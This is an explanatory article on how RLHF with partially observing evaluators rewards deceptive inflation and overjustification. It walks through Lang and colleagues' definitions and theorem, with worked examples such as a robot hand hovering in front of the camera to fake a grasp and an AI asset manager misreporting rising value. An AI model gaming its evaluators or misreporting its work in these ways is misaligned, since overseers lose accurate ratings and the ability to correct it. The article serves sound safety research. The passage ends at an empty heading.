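# The gap between learned reward and true objective in RLHF, and how it produces overjustification

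## Background: learning a reward from human judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write a formula for what it should do. People repeatedly pick the better of two outputs from the system. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the system then trains to get high scores from the reward model. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have used it or a variant for their models.

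The people who choose between the system's outputs may not know everything it did. Training then rewards whatever looks good to them, sometimes even when other behaviour would be better. Deception is the familiar worry. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes a second failure, overjustification, in which the system gives up some of the real value of its work to make the work look better to an evaluator who would otherwise underrate it.

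In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, explained the difference between deception and overjustification to the interviewer, Filan, with an example from childhood. Parents ask a child to clean the house, but the child would rather go out and play. The child can deceive them by sweeping the debris under the couch, so that the house looks cleaner than it is. Or the child can overjustify by carrying the broom through the living room, where the parents are watching television, on the way to every other room, even when that is the longer route. This child really is cleaning, and the parents get a more accurate idea of how much, but the job takes longer and they did not want someone walking past the television with a broom. Emmons pointed out that this makes the parents worse off, even though it wins the child the good opinion the child wanted.

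In RLHF, the "justification" in "overjustification" means correcting an evaluator's low estimate, and "over" means doing so at the expense of the task. This sense doesn't involve motivation, unlike the overjustification effect in psychology, which is the loss of intrinsic motivation that an outside incentive can cause.

### States, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a number measuring how well it did, and adjusts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains the basic terms using a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current situation, in this case the room's temperature. The action is what the system does next, which is to turn the heater on or off. The policy is the rule that picks the action, such as turning the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. The reward is a number given at each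 moment, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run. Its return, written G, is the sum of the rewards in that run. A run with readings of 65, 67, 69 and 70 has a return of 2, because only the last two are within two degrees of 70. Many textbooks use a discount factor to shrink later rewards, but RLHF for language models usually omits it. The same policy can produce different trajectories in different runs, so we measure a policy by its average return, written J. The best policy has the highest J.

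For a chatbot, the state is the user's question, the action is the whole answer, and the trajectory ends after one step. An AI agent that works on the user's computer has much longer trajectories, which include files, web pages and error messages that the user may never look at.

A thermostat's reward function can be written in one line, but it is not clear how to write one for a robot that should scramble an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A rough formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. People can still recognise a well-scrambled egg, and RLHF only requires them to make judgments of this kind.

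### The procedure

Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots. People watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better or both as equal. If they said the two were impossible to compare, the researchers dropped the pair. The hired evaluators typically took three to five seconds per comparison and between half an hour and five hours per task. The researchers then fitted a neural network, the reward model, to the choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it could. All three steps ran at the same time, with new clips from the improving policy going back to the evaluators. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement for which nobody had a good formula.

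The version for language models follows the same pattern. Lambert treats InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022, as the standard recipe. OpenAI first taught a text predictor to answer questions by example. It then fitted a reward model to comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and used another set of about 31,000 prompts to train the answering model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

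To get from choices to numbers, the second step needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, also known as the Bradley-Terry model. It treats people as somewhat unreliable judges who get more reliable as the difference grows. For two trajectories A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(A) − G(B))))

where β is a positive number, the inverse temperature, that sets how sharp the evaluator's judgment is. Take β = 1. If A and B have the same return, the evaluator picks each half the time. If A's return is higher by 1, the evaluator picks A about 73% of the time; if it is higher by 2, about 88%; if it is higher by 4, about 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

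Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the rule gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the rule gave to the evaluator's choice. Suppose the model scores A two points above B. If the evaluator picked A, the penalty is about 0.13. If the evaluator picked B, it is about 2.13, and training pulls the two scores towards each other. The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to all of them would not change it.

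Real evaluators also make mistakes on easy cases, which the plain rule hardly allows for. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that evaluators answer at random one time in ten. This lowers the 88% above to about 84% and caps the probability at 95%, however large the difference in return.

### Human feedback in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and says it mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to define. For mathematics and code, developers rely on a program that compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0, usually without a reward model. The computing power used for this kind of training has grown very fast since late 2024.

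AI models have also taken over much of the comparing. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats human data as noisy but low in bias, and AI data as less noisy but more biased. Where no automatic check exists, developers also have AI judges grade answers against a rubric, a checklist specific to the prompt. People are still involved, and according to Lambert much of the industry regards human data as a major technical advantage. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 includes preference data from reinforcement learning in the training text, though such preferences can come from people or from other models.

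Changing the judge does not by itself remove the problem. An AI judge that reads only the final answer has the same partial view as a person who reads only that answer. An answer that only looks right is less likely to pass a test suite, but the suite covers only the cases somebody wrote into it.

### What perfect feedback would recover

It helps to know how well RLHF could work if nothing went wrong. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, supply the benchmark. Assume that evaluators see complete trajectories, that they follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, and that they answer an unlimited number of comparisons. Show them the same pair often enough and the share of picks for A settles at the true probability P. The rule then runs backwards:

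G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

If an evaluator picks trajectory A over trajectory B 88% of the time, A's return is higher by about 2 (again with β = 1). Comparing every trajectory with the same B gives all the returns up to one unknown constant, the return of B. This constant adds the same amount to every policy's average return, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Under these assumptions, RLHF therefore recovers the best policy.

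Comparing whole trajectories does not recover the reward of each individual state. A reward function that rewards progress early and subtracts the same amount later can give every trajectory the same total as one that gives reward only at the end, so the comparisons cannot distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how much the reward can vary without changing the comparisons. This ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy, since J depends only on the totals.

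Oddly, the result requires the evaluator to make mistakes. Suppose a bad, a middling and a good trajectory have returns of 0, 1 and 10 in one case, and 0, 9 and 10 in another. A flawless evaluator makes the same choices in both cases because the order is the same, yet the best policy may differ. A policy that gets the bad or the good trajectory with equal probability has an average return of 5. This is better than always getting the middling trajectory in the first case, but worse in the second. An evaluator who follows the Boltzmann rule prefers middling to bad about 73% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second, so enough data will show which case holds.

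Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that all this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. Lang and colleagues go further and call the Boltzmann assumption false in practice. They keep it because it is optimistic, so they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those that appear with evaluators who fit it. That seems a fair way to use the assumption, as long as nobody mistakes it for a description of real feedback.

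### Three quantities called reward

People who write about RLHF use the word "reward" for at least three things. The true return is the value of a trajectory by the standard that the designers care about. Nobody can measure it directly; Lang, in a blog post that accompanies *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describes it as implicit, something in a person's head. The apparent return is the value that an evaluator would expect the trajectory to have, given what they saw of it. The third is the score that the fitted reward model outputs, which is the only one of the three that the policy trains on.

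The proxy gap, the difference between what training maximises and the true objective, therefore has two parts:

model score − true return = (apparent return − true return) + (model score − apparent return)

Suppose a trajectory's true value to the designer is 3, an evaluator would rate it 5, and the reward model gives it 6. The proxy gap is 3, of which 2 is between designer and evaluator and 1 is between evaluator and model. If every trajectory had this same gap, it would do no harm, for the same reason that the unknown constant does none. The gap does harm when it varies between trajectories, because training then favours those with larger gaps.

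More comparisons generally narrow the gap between evaluator and model, which comes from limited data and imperfect fitting, but they don't narrow the gap between designer and evaluator. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 post on the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes an early example of this second gap. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on screen. The reward model correctly predicted the evaluators' judgments, since they did think the clips looked good. Ten times as many comparisons from the same camera would have confirmed the high score. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

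In the benchmark case both gaps vanish, up to the harmless constant. Lang and colleagues assume, as the benchmark does, a single evaluator with unlimited patience who follows the Boltzmann rule and whose stable values match the true objective. They drop only the assumption that the evaluator sees everything, so any failure in their model comes from the gap between designer and evaluator.

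## How an evaluator's partial view becomes the learned reward

Suppose the robot hand that learned to block the camera's view of an object can do one of three things in a run. It can grasp the object, hover between the camera and the object, or visibly miss. Using made-up numbers, say that grasping has a true return of 4 and the other two outcomes have a true return of 0. Grasping and hovering look the same on camera.

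### From trajectory to choice

In the model that Lang and colleagues use, the policy produces a trajectory s, and the evaluator sees an observation of it, O(s), which in this case is the video. The evaluator then forms a belief, B, which gives a probability to each trajectory s′ that could lie behind the video. Finally, they average the true returns of those trajectories, weighted by the probabilities. This average is the apparent return:

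G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

The evaluator does this for both trajectories in a comparison and chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with apparent returns in place of true ones.

Suppose an evaluator who sees an apparent grasp thinks it is 75% likely to be real. The apparent return is then 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3, whether the robot grasped the object or only hovered. A visible miss has an apparent return of 0. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers hovering to a visible miss about 95% of the time, although both are worthless. Between a real grasp and hovering, the evaluator picks each half the time, whereas someone who could see everything would pick the grasp about 98% of the time.

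This evaluator wants the right thing, knows that their view is limited and does the arithmetic correctly. Their belief can still be poor, since the model only requires the probabilities to add up to 1. Lang and colleagues also show how an ideal reasoner would derive B from knowledge of the environment and the camera and a prior guess about which policies are likely, but their results don't depend on B being derived this way.

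### What RLHF infers from the choices

The training data contain the evaluator's choices and not the beliefs behind them. Naive RLHF treats each choice as a judgment of the trajectory itself, by someone who saw all of it. It therefore looks for a return function, call it G̃, that would make the observed choice probabilities come out of the Boltzmann rule. The calculation is the one that recovers the true return when evaluators see everything:

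G̃(s₁) − G̃(s₂) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)) = G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂)

Here P is the probability that the evaluator prefers s₁ to s₂, and the second equality holds because the evaluator actually chose by apparent return. So G̃ equals G_obs, up to the usual harmless constant. In the example, RLHF learns returns of 3 for a grasp, 3 for hovering and 0 for a miss, while the true returns are 4, 0 and 0.

Training the policy on G_obs means maximising its average:

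J_obs(π) = Σ P(s under π) × G_obs(s), summed over all trajectories s

where π is the policy. Lang and colleagues state the result as their Proposition 4.1: with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, a policy is optimal by the return function that RLHF learns if it maximises J_obs.

Suppose a policy that tries to grasp the object succeeds 60% of the time and visibly misses otherwise. Its average true return is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and its average apparent return is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A policy that always hovers has a true return of 0 and an apparent return of 3, so RLHF favours hovering.

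Reordering the same sum makes the error easier to see. J weights each trajectory's true return by how often that trajectory happens, while J_obs weights it by the average probability the evaluator gives that trajectory while the policy runs. The hovering policy never grasps, but the evaluator gives a grasp 75% probability every time, so grasps contribute 0.75 × 4 = 3 to J_obs.

The proposition describes the optimal policy and does not establish whether training reaches it. Emmons told Filan that the paper takes the RLHF-optimal policy as given and examines its properties. He and his coauthors had not yet analysed how the learning process would reach such a policy or what less than optimal policies look like.

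### Why more comparisons don't help

After 100 comparisons between a grasp and hovering, the share of choices for the grasp will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 50%. After 10,000, it will be within about half a point. The estimated difference gets more precise but converges on 0, while the true difference is 4.

New evaluators watching through the same camera would not change this either. They may disagree about how likely a grasp is, which would change how hovering compares with a visible miss. But a grasp and hovering produce the same video, so no evaluator can prefer one to the other. In the conversation with Filan, Emmons gives the extreme case of a robot that turns off the lights before it starts work. A person can have perfectly calibrated expectations about what robots do in the dark and still have no evidence about what this one did. Only a different observation,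 such as the view from a second camera, helps, because it changes O.

### What each assumption does

The calculation works because the evaluator's choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, so each probability corresponds to one difference in apparent return. Emmons distinguishes the noise in these choices from the evaluator's partial view, which determines which facts about the world the evaluator considers.

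Lang and colleagues regard Boltzmann choice as optimistic, but they also give an example where no other choice rule would help. An agent has three actions, a, b and c. Action c is the best, but it occasionally produces the result of a instead of its usual result. The usual result of c looks the same to the evaluator as the result of b, so RLHF must give the two results the same score. If this score is higher than the score for a's result, b is optimal under the learned reward, because it always produces the higher-scoring result. If it is lower, a is optimal. Whatever probabilities the evaluator chooses with, c can at best tie with the others.

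Real evaluators also consider things the model leaves out. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Both clips may end well, but an evaluator who expects the trained car to drive badly has a reason to prefer the longer road. In a study with human participants, they found that priming people with different ideas of an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. This supports the general view that feedback depends on evaluators' beliefs. But these beliefs are about what the agent would do next, and B covers only beliefs about what it has already done.

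Deterministic observations mean that the same trajectory always looks the same, though it can still be ambiguous, as the robot hand shows. The calculation fails without this assumption. Suppose an unreliable camera makes a trajectory appear to have a return of 4 half the time and 0 the other half, and the evaluator compares it with one that always appears to have a return of 0. The evaluator picks the first trajectory 98% of the time when the camera works and 50% when it doesn't, or 74% overall. Inverting the Boltzmann rule at 74% gives a return difference of about 1.05, but the difference in average apparent return is 2. RLHF still learns something from such data, but it is no longer G_obs.

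Observations in the model also depend only on the state of the world, not directly on what the agent does, which leaves out agents that report on their own work. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it isn't. The omission is quite large for chatbots and coding agents, which usually finish with a summary of what they did.

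The policy, unlike the evaluator, sees the full state. It can therefore behave differently in situations that the evaluator cannot tell apart, and find whichever behaviour has the highest apparent return. Filan suggested that the result would probably extend to an agent with a limited view, as long as it sees in finer detail than the evaluator, and Emmons said that follow-up work might cover such cases. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies an agent that gets only noisy observations of a hidden state and has to estimate that state with a learned model of its environment. Errors in the model carry over to the reward the agent infers, adding to the error that comes from the evaluator.

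The evaluator's belief depends only on the observation, not on the policy being evaluated. In the example, the evaluator still assigns a 75% chance to a real grasp even after the policy has switched to only hovering. An evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would estimate its average return correctly, so J_obs would equal J. Real evaluators are presumably somewhere between these two cases. They may notice that something has changed, and the priming study suggests that their assumptions about an agent do change, though they don't always become more accurate.

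The last assumption is that RLHF learns a return for each whole trajectory, which need not be a sum of rewards for single states. G_obs often can't be written as such a sum, because the value an evaluator gives to one moment can depend on what they see later. For example, if the last frame of a video shows the object in the robot's hand, the evaluator becomes more confident that an earlier, hidden moment was a real grasp.

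The assumption is harmless for a chatbot, because the trajectory is one answer and the reward model scores it as a whole. It fits Christiano and colleagues' robots less well, because their reward model scored each moment and added up the scores. Emmons thinks learning rewards for single states might even help. A learner could infer that the evaluator ranked some trajectories higher because of one good aspect, and the policy could then produce that aspect without the display that came with it. The child in the example would clean the house without carrying the broom past the television. Proposition 4.1 doesn't cover this kind of learner.

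### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons directly. DPO still learns an implicit reward function, which can also go wrong.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, set out how it works. When developers train a language model with ordinary RLHF, they usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model could represent every possible policy, the best policy under this penalty would have a simple form, which one can solve for the reward:

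reward(answer) = λ × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) + a constant for the question

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The constant cancels when an evaluator compares two answers to the same question. DPO puts the rest into the Boltzmann rule and adjusts the language model until the rule predicts the evaluator's choices. Take λ = 1. If training has made answer A about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and has left answer B alone, the implicit reward of A is higher by ln 7.4, or about 2. The rule then predicts that evaluators prefer A about 88% of the time.

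Lang and colleagues use a more general method to show that their result carries over. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) also does without a reward model, and uses the Q-function, which gives the total reward to expect after taking an action in a state. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the Q-function can be fitted to the comparisons directly. Hejna and Sadigh prove that their method converges to the optimal policy for the reward function that best fits the preferences, allowing for a term that keeps the rewards from growing without limit. For one-step tasks, such as answering a question, the method becomes DPO. Lang and colleagues argue that if the preferences come from partial observations, the implicit return function is G_obs, and everything that follows from maximising J_obs also follows here.

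This argument seems right about what DPO aims at, but less secure about the policy it produces. One reason is that the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes DPO maximise J_obs minus the penalty rather than J_obs alone, as in ordinary RLHF for language models. The other reason is that real language models cannot represent every possible policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can then go wrong even with unlimited and perfectly clean comparisons. In their example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter that makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO increases the parameter to fit them. The second answer, which is the best, becomes less probable, and the average reward falls below that of the starting model. So DPO trained on partial observations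 can add its own error to the evaluator's.

### Limited time and expertise

Evaluators often can't judge an answer even when they can see all of it. They may have only two minutes to read a long answer, or lack the training to follow it. Emmons told Filan that this was part of the motivation for studying evaluators with a partial view, and explained the connection using chess, where players look ahead through a tree of possible moves. If an AI can examine ten times as many positions as its human opponent, the value of a position that only the AI has examined is like a fact that only the AI can see. Emmons added that the paper doesn't treat this precisely. It contains no theorem about evaluators with limited time or computing power.

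The original model doesn't fit such cases well because it represents the evaluator's uncertainty as a belief about which trajectory happened. Someone who reads a complete mathematical proof knows exactly which text is in front of them but can still be unsure whether it is correct. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes trajectories in terms of features, such as the correctness of a proof. To get the true return, multiply how strongly each feature is present by how much the evaluator values it, then add up the results. The apparent return uses how strongly the evaluator believes each feature to be present. If a correct proof is worth 10 and the evaluator is 90% sure that a faulty one is correct, the faulty proof has an apparent return of 9 and a true return of 0, even though the evaluator saw the whole proof.

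The 2024 model is a special case of this one. Lang and Forré also think features are more realistic, since people don't form probabilities over entire sequences of states. They assume for simplicity that the evaluator reports apparent returns directly, but the calculation from choices would work the same way, as long as the choices follow the Boltzmann rule and the apparent return stays the same each time the evaluator sees the same thing.

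A lack of expertise fits this requirement fairly well, because someone who cannot spot a certain kind of error will probably miss it every time. A lack of time fits less well, because a hurried evaluator may read the beginning of one answer and the end of another, which has the same effect as the unreliable camera. The remedies also differ, since a second camera would expose the hovering hand, but a second copy of a proof wouldn't help someone who can't follow it.

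## Overjustification and deceptive inflation: definitions and theorem

An evaluator can rate a trajectory too high or too low. A policy scores better in training if the evaluator overrates it more, but also if the evaluator underrates it less, so Lang and colleagues measure the two mistakes separately. The overestimation error, E+, is the amount by which a trajectory's apparent return exceeds its true return. The underestimation error, E-, is the amount by which the apparent return falls short:

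E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E-(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For the robot hand, a real grasp (true return 4, apparent return 3) has an E+ of 0 and an E- of 1. Hovering in front of the camera (true return 0, apparent return 3) has an E+ of 3 and an E- of 0. For a visible miss, both errors are 0.

For a policy π, E+(π) and E-(π) are the averages of these errors over the trajectories that π produces. The policy that tries to grasp and succeeds 60% of the time has an average E- of 0.6 and an average E+ of 0. The policy that always hovers has an average E+ of 3 and an average E- of 0.

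Averaging overestimates and underestimates separately keeps them from cancelling. Suppose the evaluator overestimates the return by 2 points on half of a policy's runs and underestimates it by 2 points on the other half. The policy's average apparent return equals its average true return, although the evaluator is wrong about every run. E+(π) and E-(π) are both 1. Their sum, 2, is the average size of the evaluator's mistakes, and their difference, 0, is the net effect of those mistakes on the policy's average apparent return.

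### Four ways to change the errors

A new policy can raise or lower either error. Raising one makes the evaluator's estimates less accurate, which Lang and colleagues describe as misleading. Lowering one makes the estimates more accurate, which they describe as informing. The child who has to clean the house could do any of the four:

| Change | Effect on the parents | Example | Apparent return, if true return stays the same |
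|---|---|---|---|
| E+ rises | Misleads | Sweep debris under the couch | Rises |
| E+ falls | Informs | Lift the couch to show what is under it | Falls |
| E- rises | Misleads | Clean a room the parents never enter, instead of one they can see | Falls |
| E- falls | Informs | Carry the broom past the television | Rises |

Training on apparent return favours only sweeping debris under the couch, which Lang and colleagues call inflating, and carrying the broom past the television, which they call justifying. The parents might learn just as much if the child lifted the couch to show them what is under it, but a child who wants a high rating has no reason to do so.

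### The two definitions

Justifying is often desirable, so Lang and colleagues add a condition that identifies the harmful cases. They also add a condition to inflating. Both definitions compare a policy π with a reference policy π_ref.

Deceptive inflation (their Definition 4.3) means that the evaluator overestimates π by more, on average, and that π also looks better:

E+(π) > E+(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

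Overjustification (Definition 4.4) means that the evaluator underestimates π by less, on average, and that π is actually worse:

E-(π) < E-(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

The idea of deception comes from *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, which counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. As Emmons explained to Filan, the rise in E+ in the formula represents the false belief, and the rise in J_obs represents the good rating that the policy pursues.

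Neither condition depends on what the system knows or intends. Emmons said this was deliberate, because he and his coauthors wanted to cover a robot that learns by trial and error to leave people with false beliefs, even if it has no model of how people form them. Park and colleagues also count it as deception when language models imitate common mistakes in their training data. They acknowledge that some people would disagree, because the system may not know that the resulting beliefs are false.

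A definition of deception that doesn't require intent can give strange results. Emmons imagined a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone so gullible that they conclude it has cleaned the whole house. Under the formal definition, the robot could count as deceptive. He answered that the definition best fits intuition when the policy results from training. RLHF would select for opening refrigerator doors only if doing so earned the robot better ratings, and in that case calling the robot deceptive seems fair.

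The robot hand example shows a similar problem with the definition of overjustification. When the hand hovers instead of trying to grasp, E+ rises from 0 to 3 and apparent return from 1.8 to 3, so hovering is deceptive inflation, as expected. But E- also falls from 0.6 to 0, and true return from 2.4 to 0, so hovering counts as overjustification too. Yet the hand hasn't shown the evaluator anything true. E- fell only because the hand stopped producing real grasps, which the evaluator underrated.

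In conversation, Emmons described overjustification as accepting a loss in order to reduce the evaluator's underestimation. The formula requires only that both quantities be lower, whether or not the policy gave up one to reduce the other. A policy can therefore meet the definition without justifying anything, and telling the two cases apart requires looking at its behaviour.

### Why informing can be a fault

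Giving accurate information can be a failure of training when it takes time away from the task. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the other 45 to discuss what to do next. Or the student could spend the whole hour going through last week's work in much more detail. The adviser would know more about the work, but they would have no time left to plan.

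Feedback can favour the longer account. In a made-up example, last week's work is worth 6 and planning the next steps is worth 3. The adviser thinks the work is worth only 2 after a 15-minute summary, but values it correctly at 6 after a full hour.

| | True return | Apparent return | E- |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary, then planning | 6 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 |
| Full hour on last week's work | 6 | 6 | 0 |

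An adviser who rated the meetings by apparent return would prefer the full hour, 6 to 5, although its true return is lower. This is overjustification, because E- falls from 4 to 0 and true return falls from 9 to 6. E+ is 0 in both meetings because the student never exaggerates, and the adviser judges the worse meeting accurately. If they could have stayed another 45 minutes without lowering the true return, the same detailed account would have been justification but not overjustification.

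Emmons gave Filan another example, in which a robot washes the dishes in a room without a camera and, to get credit, comes out holding a clean porcelain plate. This wastes time and leaves the plate in the wrong place, and the robot might drop it. The example reminded Filan of costly signalling in economics, though Emmons noted that here the person who receives the signal bears the cost.

An overjustifying policy can still be underrated. If the adviser valued the work at 5.5 after the full hour, the student would still have an underestimation error of 0.5, and the full hour would still get the higher rating. Lang and colleagues construct small examples in which a policy that is optimal under RLHF is better than it looks but not the best available, and others in which such a policy looks better than it is but no policy is better. Whether the evaluator overrates or underrates a policy is therefore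 a poor guide to whether training went wrong. Judging that requires comparing the policy's errors and returns with those of another policy.

### The theorem and its proof

The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes deterministic observations. Let π* be a policy that maximizes true return but not apparent return. Let π_obs be a policy that maximizes apparent return, and is therefore optimal under naive RLHF, but does not maximize true return. Then π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

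The proof by Lang and colleagues starts with a single trajectory. If the evaluator overrates it by 3, then E+ is 3, E- is 0, and E+ minus E- is 3. If the evaluator underrates it by 1, then E+ is 0, E- is 1, and the difference is −1. If the evaluator gets it right, both are 0. So for every trajectory,

E+(s) − E-(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s)

Averaging both sides over the trajectories that a policy produces gives the same relation for policies:

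E+(π) − E-(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

This is 0 − 0.6 = 1.8 − 2.4 for the policy that tries to grasp and 3 − 0 = 3 − 0 for the hovering policy.

Now write the equation once for π_obs and once for π*, subtract, and collect the terms:

[E+(π_obs) − E+(π*)] + [E-(π*) − E-(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]

The left side is the rise in overestimation plus the fall in underestimation, and the right side is the gain in apparent return plus the loss of true return. Both terms on the right are positive because π_obs looks better than π* but is worse. The left side must therefore also be positive, so at least one of its terms is positive, which means that E+ rose, E- fell, or both.

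If E+ rose, π_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since it also looks better than π*. If E- fell, π_obs meets the definition of overjustification, since it is also worse than π*.

The proof needs deterministic observations only for the earlier result that naive RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. The algebra works for any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, regardless of how they were found or what the evaluator believes. Much of this generality follows directly from the definitions.

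The theorem concerns averages, so in some runs π_obs may well mislead the evaluator less than π* would. The evaluator's errors can also involve events that no policy controls. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the environment is sometimes lucky and sometimes not, and the policy that RLHF favours hides the bad luck and gives up true reward to reveal the good luck.

### Ties

Both definitions use strict inequalities, so the theorem needs a condition for each. π_obs has strictly lower true return than π* because π* maximizes true return and π_obs does not. It also has strictly higher apparent return, since it maximizes apparent return and π* does not.

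The theorem requires that π* is not also among the policies with the highest apparent return. In their appendix, Lang and colleagues restate the theorem without this requirement, which makes it false. Suppose the robot hand can grasp the object every time, and the evaluator is certain that anything that looks like a grasp is one. Always grasping has a true return of 4 and an apparent return of 4. Always hovering has a true return of 0 but also an apparent return of 4, so it is optimal under RLHF. Yet it meets neither definition. E+ rises from 0 to 4, but apparent return doesn't rise, so it is not deceptive inflation. E- is 0 for both policies, so it is not overjustification.

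Such ties can occur whenever a fake success looks exactly like a real one. The simplest repair would be to relax the definition of deceptive inflation to require only that apparent return be at least as high as before. Hovering would then count as deceptive inflation, and the same proof would work, because the loss of true return alone makes the right side positive.

### How much value is lost

The same equation also shows how large the loss is. Moving the gain in apparent return to the other side gives

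J(π*) − J(π_obs) = [E+(π_obs) − E+(π*)] + [E-(π*) − E-(π_obs)] − [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)]

or in words,

lost true return = rise in E+ + fall in E- − gain in apparent return

Lang and colleagues do not state this formula, but it is a rearrangement of their identity. For the student who talks for the full hour, it gives 0 + 4 − 1 = 3, the value of the missing discussion. For the hovering hand compared with the hand that tries to grasp, it gives 3 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 2.4.

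Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, present a simpler version of the result that combines both errors into one quantity, J_obs − J. They state that this quantity must rise by at least as much as true return falls. Their inequality follows from the formula by dropping the gain in apparent return, which cannot be negative for a policy that maximises apparent return. The full formula also shows which of the two errors changed.

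If an evaluator's errors are small everywhere, the loss is small too. An evaluator who never misjudges a trajectory by more than half a point can at worst overrate π_obs by half a point and underrate π* by the same amount. The policy that RLHF favours, π_obs, is then at most 1 point worse than the best policy, π*.

The formula also limits overjustification, but not deceptive inflation. E- cannot fall below zero, so if E+ does not rise, the loss must be smaller than E-(π*), the amount by which the evaluator underrates the best policy. The adviser underrated the efficient meeting by 4, so a student who relied on honest explanation alone could have gained a better rating only by giving up less than 4. If the adviser had understood the short summary perfectly, honest explanation that made the meeting any worse could not have gained a better rating.

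Deceptive inflation has no such limit, because it depends on how good the worst available behaviour can look. An evaluator may judge excellent work with perfect accuracy and still rate a worthless imitation highly. Evaluators who recognise good work therefore face little risk from overjustification alone, but that ability doesn't limit their risk from deception.

### The choice of reference policy

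Everything above is relative to a reference policy, which Lang and colleagues loosely describe as the one you would have had without some intervention. In the theorem, the intervention is the evaluator's partial view, and the reference policy is the one with the highest true return.

Emmons told Filan that he and his coauthors had gone through several versions of the definitions and checked them against thought experiments. In one, a robot stands still when it could have been reading you the phone book, so you don't know which name is on page 79. You would know more if the robot had read to you, but few people would call it deceptive. The definitions don't classify it as deceptive either, because they count only errors about return, and the name on page 79 doesn't affect return. They also compare the robot with one that completes its task, not with one that teaches you as much as possible.

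Filan saw two remaining oddities. The best policy may itself leave the evaluator with false beliefs, so another policy that misleads the evaluator somewhat less would not count as deceptive. The best policy may also be extraordinarily informative in ways that no real system could learn, so an ordinary policy may count as deceptive because it is less informative. Emmons said that he and his coauthors had considered a template that let anyone choose their own reference policy. They decided against publishing it because the choice changed the meaning of the definitions so much that people could easily make mistakes.

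Filan also asked whether the theorem would still hold with a different reference policy, and Emmons thought it would not. He is right that it does not hold for every reference, since a policy compared with itself meets neither definition, however bad it is. But the reference does not have to be the best possible policy. The proof works with any reference that is truly better than the trained policy but looks worse.

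This is useful because nobody knows the best policy for most real tasks. Suppose a developer audits two versions of a coding agent thoroughly enough to measure their true returns, and finds that the newer version does worse work but gets higher ratings from ordinary evaluators. The newer version must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the older one, even if the older one was far from optimal. The developer would have to measure the evaluators' errors as well as the average returns to tell which.

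### Where the name comes from

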